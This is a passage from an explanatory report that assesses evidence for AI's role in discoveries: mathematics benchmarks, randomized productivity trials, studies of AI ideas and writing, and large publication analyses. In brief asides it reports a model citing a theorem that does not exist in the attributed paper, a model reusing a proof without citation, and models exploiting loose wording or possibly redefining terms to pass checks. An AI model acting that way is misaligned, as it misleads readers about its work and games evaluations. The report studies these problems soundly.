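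The figure of "at least five out of ten" came from several versions of a model, an unstated number of attempts and some human guidance, so it isn't an ordinary success rate. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to better models and how much to the staff. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated that AI had solved roughly six to eight of the ten problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). But nobody had formally graded the proofs, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department some were nearly impossible to check.

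#### The second batch

The organisers ran every system themselves on the next ten problems, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. The mathematicians who contributed problems agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system that kept their data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. Each contributor or team also wrote a statement in advance, explaining what was new in their proof and how hard the problem had been. The organisers then tried several existing models on the candidate problems for up to 30 minutes each, and dropped two that followed quickly from published results.

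Four systems were tested between 28 May and 1 June. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which were harnesses (programs that call a model many times and check or combine its answers). Each system had 24 hours and one try at each problem.

Thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions (a technical fault had prevented one system from answering one problem). They knew the systems only by code names, such as Ocelot and Badger. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only corrections minor enough that a referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without another review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

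The referees' reports are more informative than the total. On Problem 5, about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances, one system found a correct proof that differed from the contributors' own. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to find theirs. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that matched the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem.

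Problem 2 shows how contamination can remain despite all these precautions. You can make a Möbius band by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends, but only if the strip is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Richard Schwartz published a proof of this in 2025, after working on it off and on for about four years. For First Proof he posed a variant that his published results did not directly cover. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years.

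Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. One followed it line by line in places and kept his labels, but never cited him. The main ideas in the solution to Problem 2 were already online, although the solution itself had never been. Because Schwartz had written down beforehand which ideas mattered and where they came from, readers can see that the systems adapted an existing proof, which is harder than copying a proof but much easier than discovering one.

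People had already proved the main result in every problem, so AI's causal contribution to those results was zero, as it was when Google's co-scientist reproduced the Penadés team's finding. The test can show only what AI might have contributed if nobody had proved the results first. The contributors reported needing several days for one problem and four to five months for another, while no system had more than a day. This gives some idea of how much time AI might have saved, but the contributors also had to find the questions. Some problems also asked for a proof of a particular statement, which revealed to the systems that the statement was true.

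#### The third batch

In October the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each problem. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives the number of correct solutions, counting a score of 0.5 or more as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

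| System | Models it used | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

These scores depend on more than the underlying model. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to submit answers to five problems, so it was right on three of the five it did submit. MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. ProofCouncil solved two more and cost $1,888, compared with $36.

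ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than they had in the second batch. By itself, this is weak evidence of progress, because there were only ten problems and they were different from those in the second batch. If the problems were a random sample, a system that solved seven could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The drop in the cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten problems, from $117 to $36, is clearer evidence.

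Attribution had also improved, but the referees considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Every problem now has a correct solution, so the organisers may need harder problems to distinguish the best systems. The next batch is due in January 2027.

### FrontierMath Erdős

One way to make a test harder is to use open problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website. Each had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dating up to 2022.

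To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. Adamczewski and Bloom compared every definition in a submission with their own copy, because a model could otherwise make the conjecture trivially true by redefining a term.

Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and an early version of GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other models resolved none. A difference of two successes could easily be luck, but when Epoch AI later repeated those two problems, GPT-6 Astra solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other models had each failed on both, so GPT-6 Astra was probably better at these problems.

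The budget rule excluded GPT-6 Astra's most famous result, which disproved a conjecture by Erdős. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same total. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest of n such numbers can be. Repeated doubling makes it half of 2^n, and mathematicians had since got it down to about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, but GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction.

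OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had calculated the model's spending using a cheaper model's prices. After Epoch AI recalculated the costs, this proof came to $405 and no longer counted toward the score, so Adamczewski and Bloom reported it separately. The proof solves what is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, and a company choosing what to announce would almost certainly have announced it.

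### Two ways to report the same attempts

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. Counting these, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI stresses that this is not a benchmark score, because the attempts did not follow the test's rules. But Epoch AI also disclosed the failures, so readers can compare the full results with what a selective announcement would have included.

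| What to report | Conjectures resolved | Total cost | Cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest solution to each | 5 | $1,586 | $317 |
| All 14 successful attempts | 5 | $4,566 | $913 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |
| Official test only | 2 of 68 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |

About 98% of the money went on attempts that solved nothing. A company could have left that out and truthfully announced that its model had solved five important conjectures, at $47 to $1,384 each. Readers might then have wrongly expected a good chance of solving another for a few hundred dollars.

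The average cost of $44,000 per conjecture isn't a good forecast for the next problem either. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 completed attempts at the five conjectures it resolved. For 56 of the others, Epoch AI completed between two and five attempts each, 172 in all, and every one failed. The model therefore seems to have had a good chance on a few problems and very little on most, a difference that is lost in the average. The success rate of 14 out of 20 is also somewhat inflated, since it covers only problems that the model solved at least once. A mathematician interested in one problem would learn more from two or three attempts at it than from the average.

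Repeated attempts produced six solutions to Problem 74 and four to Problem 126. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that each set used three distinct arguments. This makes it less likely that the model was recalling a single proof that everyone else had overlooked.

#### After September 2026

The scores date from 1 September 2026, and several newer models have come out since. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the online list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. These included the five that GPT-6 Astra had solved for Epoch AI. It had failed to solve the other 12 in Epoch AI's attempts. OpenAI's October release included solutions to many of the 17.

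The result of 17 out of 68 cannot be compared with the 3% score because, although the number of problems is the same, nobody knows how many attempts people made at them or what they spent. But it does show that 3% was a poor guide to how many of the problems AI could solve with more resources or a better model.

Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the scores. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but one Lean version that derived everything from first principles had 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument but spend its $300 before it finished translating the argument into Lean.

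Published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends. But if it left out all 17 solved conjectures, GPT-6 Astra would score zero on the remaining 51, the same as the four models that had solved nothing. The test could still show that a newer model was better than all of them, but it could no longer show that GPT-6 Astra was better than the others.

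### A random sample of conjectures

Bloom chose difficult and important problems. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only those that the previous model had left unresolved. For each model, the median attempt cost under $2.

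The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models then accepted 84% of these answers, or about 105, just over half of the sample. No experts checked the mathematics. Most of the answers that DeepMind's checker passed in December 2025 were wrong, so the number of correct answers here could be much lower than 105, even if newer models are better at checking.

Some of the counterexamples also exploited loose wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The conjecture was probably meant to exclude such cases, and a few words would repair it. The AI reviewers classed about 60% of the counterexamples that passed the check from the first two models as standard examples that a specialist would try early on.

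Even so, the contrast with 3% is striking. The models differed somewhat and the standard of proof was much lower, but the choice of problems probably explains much of the gap. A conjecture in a recent paper may have had little attention from anyone except its authors, while mathematicians have worked on most of Bloom's 68 for decades. An AI that solves one of Bloom's problems may save a field many years of work, far more than the week it might save a paper's authors by settling their conjecture.

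### What a fixed list of problems leaves out

In these tests, people choose the problems before the AI starts. Williams told Johnson it is a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. She said a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that this is probably not an interesting question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the crucial lemmas should say than to prove them.

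These tests also omit theory building, which Tao considers at least as significant as solving problems. A good definition may show its value only after other mathematicians have used it for years, so referees could hardly grade it in two days. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

An answer can also pass without containing the most valuable idea. Problem 3 in the second batch was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. Its contributors' main insight was that a conjecture about sums of numbers, from another part of mathematics, would imply the inequality, and that they could use existing work on that conjecture. ProofCouncil's answer passed because the mathematics was correct and partly new. It reduced the problem to essentially a case of the conjecture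 but did not identify the connection, and so missed a published theorem that would have given more of the solution.

Banning human help makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes the way many mathematicians use AI. A model that fails alone might succeed after one hint, and a mathematician might need only one lemma from it. Some tests set the problems in advance but let people work however they like. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes one with ten number theory problems, in which amateurs submitted some of the complete proofs. One open conjecture received a correct formal proof. Few amateurs could produce research-level proofs unaided, so AI probably made a large difference to them. To measure that difference, the organisers would have needed similar amateurs to try the same problems without AI.

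### Laboratory science and the arts

Tests like First Proof need problems whose answers someone already knows but has not published, or can check easily. In laboratory science, such answers are expensive. If five AI systems propose five different drugs for the same disease, somebody has to make and test all five. The CASP contest, which demonstrated AlphaFold's accuracy, avoids this expense because experimenters have already worked out the answers. Few other contests have copied it, partly because few questions in biology have an answer as definite as the position of an atom.

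Forecasting the results of experiments is a promising alternative. Luo and colleagues (2024) showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of each abstract, one genuine and one with its results altered. The models picked the genuine version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. However, the abstracts had already been published, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

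Hewitt and colleagues (2024) came closer to First Proof's design. They had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.90 for the unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could forecast such experiments, but people had designed and run all of them. Forecasts contribute to a discovery only if researchers use them to decide what to test, and a model that predicts opinions well may predict chemistry poorly.

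In the arts, organisers could give several AI systems and several people the same brief and have a jury assess the results without knowing who made them. That would rule out hidden attempts and undisclosed help, which the photography competitions could not do. But the jury would have to judge quickly, and many important works break with what experts admire at the time. When Picasso first showed *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to friends and fellow artists, most disliked it.

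## Controlled experiments on AI assistance in research and creative work

Measuring how much AI helps people requires comparing people who work with it and people who work without it. A jury's preference for AI systems' pictures over people's doesn't show what those people could have made with AI's help. But people who choose to use AI may also be more ambitious, have more money or work on easier problems, so they would produce more even if AI did nothing for them.

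Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial with working scientists that began in March 2026. Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company recruited 1,208 social scientists who work with numerical data. The 248 who already used coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) posted 27% more papers than the others.

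Anthropic randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of free access to its coding agent, Claude Code, and gave the 560 in the control group nothing. After six months, the group with free access had submitted or posted 3.5% more papers than the control group, with a confidence interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. The early adopters' 27% lead is not strictly comparable, because they had used coding agents for longer, but most of it probably reflects who they were rather than the effect of the agents.

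Random assignment works because a lottery selects people without regard to their ambition, money or any other trait. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The control group then shows roughly what the other group would have done without free access. A single case such as the unit distance proof has no control group, because the same people can't work through the same month both with and without AI.

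The scientists with free access to Claude Code started 14% more projects, or about 114 for every 100 they would otherwise have started. This result applies only to the group as a whole, so nobody can tell which 14 of the 114 projects were due to Claude Code.

Many people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 35% did, compared with 42% of those with free access. The trial therefore compared two free months of Claude Code with whatever people would have used instead, and that difference could be much smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. The participants also counted their own projects. Because a coding agent makes it easy to try something out in an afternoon, people who had one may have counted smaller pieces of work as projects.

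A study begun in March could hardly have become a paper by September, so the additional projects may still lead to additional papers. One of Anthropic's own models graded the papers that did appear no higher than the control group's. A trial registered as *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026) will follow economists for two years and is due to end in 2028. Many papers could appear in that time, but the tool will probably be out of date by then.

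### Measured speed and felt speed

Asking scientists whether AI helps them is much easier than running a controlled experiment, and most say that it does. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report a survey they conducted for OpenAI. Of the academics surveyed, all on a special ChatGPT plan, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that every climate scientist who took part in a study of AI-assisted writing thought AI had at least doubled their speed. About half put the gain at two to three times, and nearly a third put it at more than ten times. The study had no control group, so the scientists had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

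*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) shows how wrong such guesses can be. For this experiment, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the large open-source projects involved for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

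The programmers completed 246 tasks. They had described each one before the coin toss, so they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting a task into several smaller ones. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

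The researchers also studied 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. Waiting is less tiring than programming, which may be why the work seemed faster than it was.

The slowdown is now out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. They also knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. Even then, other programmers gained from AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three experiments with 4,867 professional programmers, in which an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and by more among the less experienced. Programmers may well still misjudge how much AI speeds them up, since a better model doesn't make it easier to estimate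 how long a task would have taken without it.

People who work faster with AI may understand their work less well. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* also describes a 2026 experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional programmers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Scientists who understand less of their own code are less likely to notice when it produces a false discovery.

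### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they do not trust the results because many programmers did not want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

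In METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the programmers who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take nine hours each and the other five would take two hours each. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. But if she withholds the five tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 10%, because only the tasks she submits are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

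The raw results suggest AI had begun to save time. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and had trouble saying how long either task had taken.

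The refusals are some evidence that AI helps, since people turned down $50 an hour to avoid working without it. But the programmers in the first experiment also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Researchers can avoid losing participants who refuse to work without AI by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of this method. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

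This shows whether an older model would have done as well, but not what people would have achieved without AI. In principle, METR could estimate that by comparing each model with the one before it, back to a time when people would still work without AI, and multiplying the gains. But a gain on one programming task may not carry over to another, and errors in each comparison would compound.

### Research ideas before and after testing

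Most breakthroughs depend on a good idea, and working faster is of little use without one. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 specialists in natural language processing to write one research idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics, and a model rewrote both sets in a uniform style. Another group of specialists then rated the ideas without knowing which were AI-generated. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged about 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas about 4.8.

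The system chose from more ideas than the specialists did. It generated 4,000 candidates for each topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Most of the specialists came up with their idea just for the study, and they had little reason to give away their best one.

Si and colleagues then tested whether the ratings predicted how the finished projects would be rated. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either the system or a person. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers rated these projects, again without knowing who had thought of them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings changed.

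| Rating | Change for AI's ideas | Change for people's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers rated AI's ideas higher than human ones on effectiveness, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, they rated AI's ideas lower, by 4.13 to 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so it is unlikely that AI's ideas went to worse researchers. A more likely explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and AI's proposals sounded more promising than they were.

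This is a reason to be careful with claims that rest on untested proposals, including the ranked hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist. But the system in the experiment is two years old and could not test its own ideas. Current agents can run many computer experiments themselves and drop the ideas that fail, so the gap may be smaller now, at least in fields where tests take little time or money.

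In practice, scientists also filter AI's suggestions. Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that the scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate while still exploring a subject. Once they are working on a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask for criticism or improvements. Filtering helps only if scientists can recognise a good idea before testing it, and the specialists who rated AI's proposals were not very good at that.

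### Stories, poems and imitations

In the arts, there is often nothing left to carry out once a work is finished, so experimenters rely on readers' ratings. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and the third for up to five. A separate group of readers then rated the stories.

Stories by writers who could ask AI for five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The usefulness score included whether a publisher might want to develop the story. Most of the gains went to writers who had done badly on a test of creative thinking. Those who had done well wrote equally good stories with or without AI.

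AI also made the stories more similar to one another, by roughly a tenth on a computer measure of similarity. Each writer still had a reason to accept the help, because it improved their own story. Someone looking at a single case would see only that improvement, so finding the loss of variety required comparing many writers who used AI with many who didn't.

Less variety could matter for breakthroughs, which are exceptional by definition. If the quality of stories follows a bell curve, and an exceptional story is one at least three standard deviations above the average, about one story in 740 is exceptional. If AI raised the average by 0.2 standard deviations but made the spread 10% narrower, the typical story would be better, but only about one in 1,070 would meet that same bar. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were in content, not the spread of their quality, so whether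 anything like this happens is unknown.

The best-known poetry experiment, by Porter and Machery (2024), used ChatGPT 3.5, a model even older than GPT-4. They had it imitate ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and used the first poems it produced rather than picking the best. They then showed 1,634 people a mixture of real poems and imitations. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to think people had written the imitations.

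Most of the participants rarely read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they found the imitations easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. The result is good evidence that ordinary readers could not detect AI poetry even then, but weak evidence that ChatGPT was creative. Eliot's style was a breakthrough because nobody had written that way before him, and ChatGPT could imitate it only because Eliot had already written in it.

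#### What a label does to ratings

In a second experiment, Porter and Machery told some participants that the poems were by people, told others they were by AI, and told the rest nothing. Participants who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower. They all judged poems from the same set, so the difference was due to what they had been told. Participants who were told nothing rated the AI imitations above the originals for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

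Lower quality therefore does not fully explain the penalty for disclosing AI use. Because of this penalty, a work's reception can be a poor guide to what AI contributed. If a publisher had sold the imitations as newly discovered poems, the reviews would probably have been better, even though AI's contribution to the text would have been the same.

#### Trained writers and trained readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues set AI a harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Writers who had, or were studying for, a master's degree in creative writing wrote short passages imitating well-known authors, and AI models did the same. Readers then chose the better passage in each pair without knowing the source of either. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public.

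When the models were given only a prompt with instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio for AI was 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The other readers had no clear preference on style but preferred AI on quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

The trained readers also agreed with each other much more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers can still have a real preference on average, even though any two of them will often disagree. The trained readers are the better guide to whether experts would judge a work important.

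The researchers then gave ChatGPT additional training on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The trained readers now also preferred the AI's writing, strongly for style and more narrowly for quality. The earlier result therefore reflected how the researchers had used the model, not a limit on what AI could write. But the improvement came from training on everything an author had written, which makes it hard to separate AI's contribution to the passage from the author's.

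### Why trials can seldom detect breakthroughs

All of these experiments measured things that happen often, such as finishing a task or liking a story. Breakthroughs are rare, and a trial must be very large to provide much evidence about a rare outcome. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 beginners into a group that could use language models for laboratory work and a group that could use only the rest of the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the first group completed the whole series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the second. If one more person in the first group had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost equal.

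Suppose that one research project in 1,000 leads to a breakthrough without AI, and that AI doubles the rate to two in 1,000. A doubling would be a historic change in how science works. The usual formula for the number of projects each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the breakthrough rate without AI, 0.001, and p₂ is the rate with AI, 0.002. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if AI made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The number 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The first factor is about 7.85 when calculated from the unrounded values of 1.96 and 0.84, the square brackets come to 0.002995, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000001. The result is about 23,500 projects in each group, or 47,000 in all.

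In a trial of that size, one would expect about 24 breakthroughs without AI and 47 with it. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about eight in either direction, so a smaller trial could easily miss the effect. The number of projects depends heavily on how rare breakthroughs are and how much AI helps:

| Breakthroughs per 10,000 projects without AI | With AI | Projects needed in each group |
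|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 20 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 282,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 235,000 |

Anthropic's trial had 960 people. If each had completed one project, and AI had doubled the breakthrough rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the chance of no breakthroughs in either group would have been about 26%. The trial found no significant increase in papers. This is evidence about AI's effect on papers, but the result would have looked much the same whether AI doubled the number of breakthroughs or had no effect on them.

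A much larger trial is possible if the help is cheap to provide. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 recent preprints and, for about half of them, emailed the authors AI-written comments in the summer of 2024. Over the next month, those authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group, an increase of about 13% but fewer than 80 additional revisions. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper.

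Even that experiment was smaller than the 47,000-project experiment needed to detect a doubling of breakthroughs, and it measured an outcome that an online archive records within a month. Experts may need years to recognise a breakthrough, and in that time the control group would start using AI, or at least read papers by people who did.

The people most likely to make a breakthrough with AI may also be missing from the trials. Anthropic left its early adopters out of the lottery because it could not take away tools they already had, and METR lost programmers who would not work without AI. Giving someone a $200 subscription is also unlike OpenAI's multimillion-dollar effort on Navier–Stokes.

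Experimenters could measure something more common that tends to come before a breakthrough, such as an idea that experts rate highly. That would need far fewer projects, but it could mislead, as the drop in the ratings of AI's research ideas shows. Experimenters who stopped at the proposals would have concluded that AI's ideas were better.

A small trial could detect AI-driven breakthroughs if breakthroughs almost never happen without AI, because chance would then explain very little of the difference between the groups. For example, organisers could take 100 important conjectures that have been open for decades, choose 50 at random and give them to an AI system for a month, while mathematicians carry on as usual with all 100. If AI solved six of its 50 and nobody solved any of the other 50, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance would be under 3%.

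Such a trial would show that AI had led to earlier solutions, but not how much earlier. Measuring that would require everyone to avoid using AI on the other 50 conjectures until somebody solved them, and mathematicians who want the answers would have little reason to agree.

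## Large-scale studies of publications, patents and drug trials

Databases of papers, patents and drug trials cover millions of projects, far more than any experiment could include. But AI was not randomly assigned to these projects, so the scientists who used it may differ from those who didn't.

A confounder is a trait that affects both who uses AI and how well they do. Funding is an obvious example. A laboratory with a large grant can pay a programmer to set up AI tools and also pay three more students, who write papers, so it would publish more than a poorer laboratory even if the tools were useless. Researchers can compare laboratories with similar grants, but they cannot match them on ambition or good judgement, because no database records those traits.

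### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences is a method for removing confounders that stay constant over time. Researchers compare how much adopters' output changed with how much the output of similar non-adopters changed over the same period. Here is an invented example:

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Non-adopters | 2 | 3 | +1 |

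Adopters of AI publish three more papers a year than non-adopters. They were already publishing two more before they adopted it, so AI can't explain most of that gap. The non-adopters' output also rose by one paper a year, perhaps because new journals opened. Subtracting that rise from the adopters' rise of two leaves one extra paper a year, which is the estimated effect of AI.

The estimate is right only if, without AI, adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters', which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' output moved together in earlier years. Even if it did, something else may have affected adopters' output when they started using AI. For example, a scientist may start using AI just after winning a grant, and the grant itself could raise their output.

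The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in papers or percentages. In the table, both groups' output grew by 50%. If the adopters' output would have grown by the same percentage as the others' without AI, it would have reached six papers anyway, and the estimated effect is zero. The same four numbers are therefore consistent with AI adding one paper a year or none.

### AI and scientists' careers

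The largest study of AI's effect on scientists mostly compares levels of output, not changes in output. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. To find papers that used AI, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts checked a sample, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and papers wrongly flagged.

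The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the decades covered came before ChatGPT, so "AI" here largely means older machine learning methods, such as programs that sort images.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became research team leaders after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

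AI is unlikely to have tripled anyone's output. Hao and colleagues found that AI users' advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which they take as a sign that AI contributed to it, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

One problem is that the study, at least in its analysis of careers, counts any scientist who has published an AI paper as an AI user. If AI papers were scattered at random at the overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. Prolific scientists would be much more likely to count as AI users even if AI did nothing for them.

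#### Whether AI narrows science

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics the papers cover. They used a language model to map each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In equal-sized samples, the AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than the other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

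AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which is a concern if AI draws scientists away from questions with little data. But the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If AI papers were added to all the work scientists would have done anyway, science would cover at least as wide a range of topics as before.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics barely changed. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before 2022, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning.

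Papers in medicine and biology seemed to lose variety faster after ChatGPT appeared, but much of this effect came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles, which make papers on unrelated subjects look alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared.

They also found that most other trends, such as those in the structure of papers, continued after 2022 much as before. This is good evidence that language models had not transformed the typical paper by 2025, but weak evidence about breakthroughs, because a hundred extra breakthroughs among 2.5 million papers would hardly change any average. The data also end before most of the famous AI results in mathematics.

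### Language models and the number of papers

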